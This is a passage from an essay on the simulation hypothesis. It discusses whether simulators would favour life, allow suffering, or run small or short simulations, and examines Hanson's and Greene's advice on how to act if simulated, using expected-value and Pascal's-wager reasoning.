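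The hypothesis that the makers like both life and inventing new physics has a lower prior than the hypothesis that they like life. The extra detail lowers the prior, as it does for a demon that wants one particular sequence of coin tosses. Our own progress with computers adds little support, because it mainly suggests that worlds with our physics produce simulations. To support the idea of makers who invent new physics, we would need to see people build worlds that have different physics, contain observers and still seem real on close inspection. Video games have different physics, but nobody who examined one closely would mistake it for a real world.

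The dilemma is a good objection to simulation as a complete explanation of fine-tuning. Someone who only wants to know why *our* constants permit life could accept the first option, that the makers copied their own constants. But that is the only option that gives us much reason to think the makers resemble us.

### Would they be interested in life?

Chalmers expects that the people running simulations will often prefer to simulate universes with life in them. This is plausible if "people" means human beings. Donahue points out that it doesn't follow for makers with alien physics, about whom we know nothing except that they can run simulations.

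Even if the makers are our descendants, the simulations we run today are mixed evidence of what they would want. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, points out that we rarely simulate worlds with billions of separately modelled people. Our simulations of the whole planet, such as climate models, treat people only in aggregate, and we run far more small games and scientific projects. If the makers' interests are like ours, they might well want to simulate living things but not a whole civilisation.

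A more specific guess is that makers would prefer to simulate interesting people. Bostrom suggests that if some simulations include only a few conscious people, famous people might appear in a disproportionate number of them, which would give a celebrity more reason to suspect she is simulated. But Thomas points out that someone with a dull life could also be part of a whole-world simulation run for the sake of its more interesting inhabitants.

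### Would they let us suffer?

Facal argues that the makers would probably be kind. A civilisation has to cooperate to build computers powerful enough to simulate a world, and cooperation requires some concern for others. He thinks this concern tends to spread over time, and cites the abolition of slavery, the spread of voting rights, the decline in homicide and the growth of animal protection. Makers with a very long history of cooperation should therefore care about the conscious beings in their simulations. Because our world is full of apparently pointless suffering, he concludes that it is probably not one of their simulations.

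Cooperation among the makers is weak evidence that they would be kind to the people they simulate. People can cooperate very well with one another and still treat outsiders terribly, and the societies that abolished slavery also built factory farms. Simulated people would have even less to offer their makers than animals have to offer us, unless the makers wanted something that only happy people could provide.

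Facal thinks it unlikely that one cruel person made our world, because simulating a universe would take the resources of many people. But the simulation argument is most persuasive if simulations take very few resources, in which case one person could presumably run a great many. Facal also considers makers who need our suffering for a greater good, such as learning to prevent a pandemic, and replies that they could have used simulated people who don't feel anything. That may not be possible if the makers need to know how conscious people behave.

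Suppose Facal is right that nearly all makers are kind, and take Chalmers's ratio of a hundred simulated populations to each original one. If only one simulated population in a hundred suffers as we do, while every original one does, then equal numbers of simulated and original populations suffer this way. Our suffering then lowers the probability that we are simulated from 99 per cent to 50. If only one simulated population in 10,000 suffers as we do, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. Facal's argument therefore counts against our being simulated, but how much depends on how rare careless or cruel makers are, and he accepts that he can't measure the effect.

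Schwitzgebel starts from the same suffering and asks what the makers would be like *if* we are simulated. They might be unable to intervene, but he thinks that anyone able to create a world could probably adjust it, for example by giving Hitler a heart attack. More likely they don't want to. He imagines a teenager who enjoys our little wars, a scientist who treats us as laboratory animals and an artist whose audience pays to be horrified. He and Facal can both be right. If most makers would have prevented our suffering, we are less likely to be simulated, but if we are simulated anyway, our makers are probably not among the kind ones. (Facal mentions another possibility, that a thousand of our years take one second of theirs and they haven't yet had time to notice.)

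### How long would the simulation last?

If we are in a simulation, it may be small or short. Schwitzgebel's extreme case is a single person in a room, in a simulation that began five minutes ago and will end in five minutes. More moderate versions contain only one city, or began ten years ago with false memories and historical records already in place. He thinks anyone who takes simulation seriously should give a substantial probability to the simulation being small or short, if we are in one. He doesn't settle whether that probability should be 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

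Chalmers replies that large, old simulations are simpler. The obvious way to produce a convincing set of fossils is to simulate the past that left them. Schwitzgebel answers that makers interested only in us might not want to simulate billions of years of prehistory, and could invent the fossils instead. We don't know which would take fewer resources.

Chalmers also points out that large simulations contain more people. If the makers run a million simulations of one person and a single simulation of a billion people, you are a thousand times more likely to be in the large one. But the odds depend on how the makers divide their resources. If every simulated person requires the same resources and the makers divide them equally between solitary people and crowded planets, you are equally likely to be in either kind of simulation.

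If we know nothing about the makers' motives, we can't be confident that they want a large, lasting world.

The makers of a simulation might end it to save computing power, whatever their final goals are. If its inhabitants begin running large simulations of their own, the computing power required could grow very quickly, and Bostrom thinks the makers might step in. Peter Jenkins concluded in 2006 that our world will probably end around the time the technology for such simulations becomes widely available, and that planning beyond that date is futile. But the makers could save the same computing power by limiting how much we use, so even with a good guess about their instrumental goal, we can't tell which method they would choose.

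### Acting on a guess

In "How to Live in a Simulation" (2001), the economist Robin Hanson advises anyone who thinks they may be in a simulation to live more for today, since it might end soon, and to care less about others, who might not be fully simulated. He also advises them to try to be entertaining, in case the makers are watching for fun.

Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak, and that other considerations partly offset them. He recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals, just as you should if you aren't simulated. But he thinks the possibility of being in a simulation could matter when people create superintelligent machines, because it may affect what those machines choose to do.

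Hanson's advice to be entertaining faces the same objection as Pascal's wager. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that we should try to believe in God, because the chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything we might lose by believing. According to the many-gods objection, there might as well be a god who rewards honest doubters and punishes people who believe for the sake of a reward. Similarly, makers who want drama might keep an entertaining person in the simulation, while makers who are studying ordinary life might remove someone who keeps showing off.

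If we are simulated, let *p* be the probability that the makers would reward drama and *q* the probability that they would punish it. Suppose that the reward and the punishment are equally large, with a value of *V*. The expected benefit of being dramatic is then

(*p* − *q*) × *V*

The two motives cancel only if *p* equals *q*. The principle of indifference would make them equal if we had no evidence either way, but even slight evidence about the makers would make them unequal. If *p* is 3 in 1,000 and *q* is 2 in 1,000, the difference is 1 in 1,000, which we then multiply by the probability that we are simulated. Chalmers puts this probability at 25 per cent or more, which gives at least 1 in 4,000. Schwitzgebel puts it between 0.1 and 1 per cent, which gives at most 1 in 100,000. Unless *V* is enormous, the ordinary drawbacks of a dramatic life will matter more.

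Pascal's reward is infinite, so any act with some chance of earning it has infinite expected utility. Even honest doubt qualifies if there might be a god who rewards it. Since all these acts have the same infinite expected utility, the calculation can't rank them. The makers of a simulation would be subject to the laws of their own world and might well be finite. They could still offer us a very long afterlife, so a small difference between *p* and *q* could matter in principle, but we would need to know their motives far more precisely than we do.

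Some motives don't have such an obvious opposite. Preston Greene warns against experiments that might prove we are simulated. If the makers want to learn how original civilisations develop, they might shut down a simulation whose inhabitants have found such proof, because it would no longer be much use to them. Other makers might be delighted and invite us into their world, but the research motive is more plausible, since studying history is an obvious reason to run an ancestor simulation. We would also lose little by avoiding the experiments. Bostrom agrees that we probably shouldn't do them, though he doubts that we could design one that worked, because the makers could fake the results. He sees no such danger in discussing the simulation argument, since people in an original civilisation would discuss it too.
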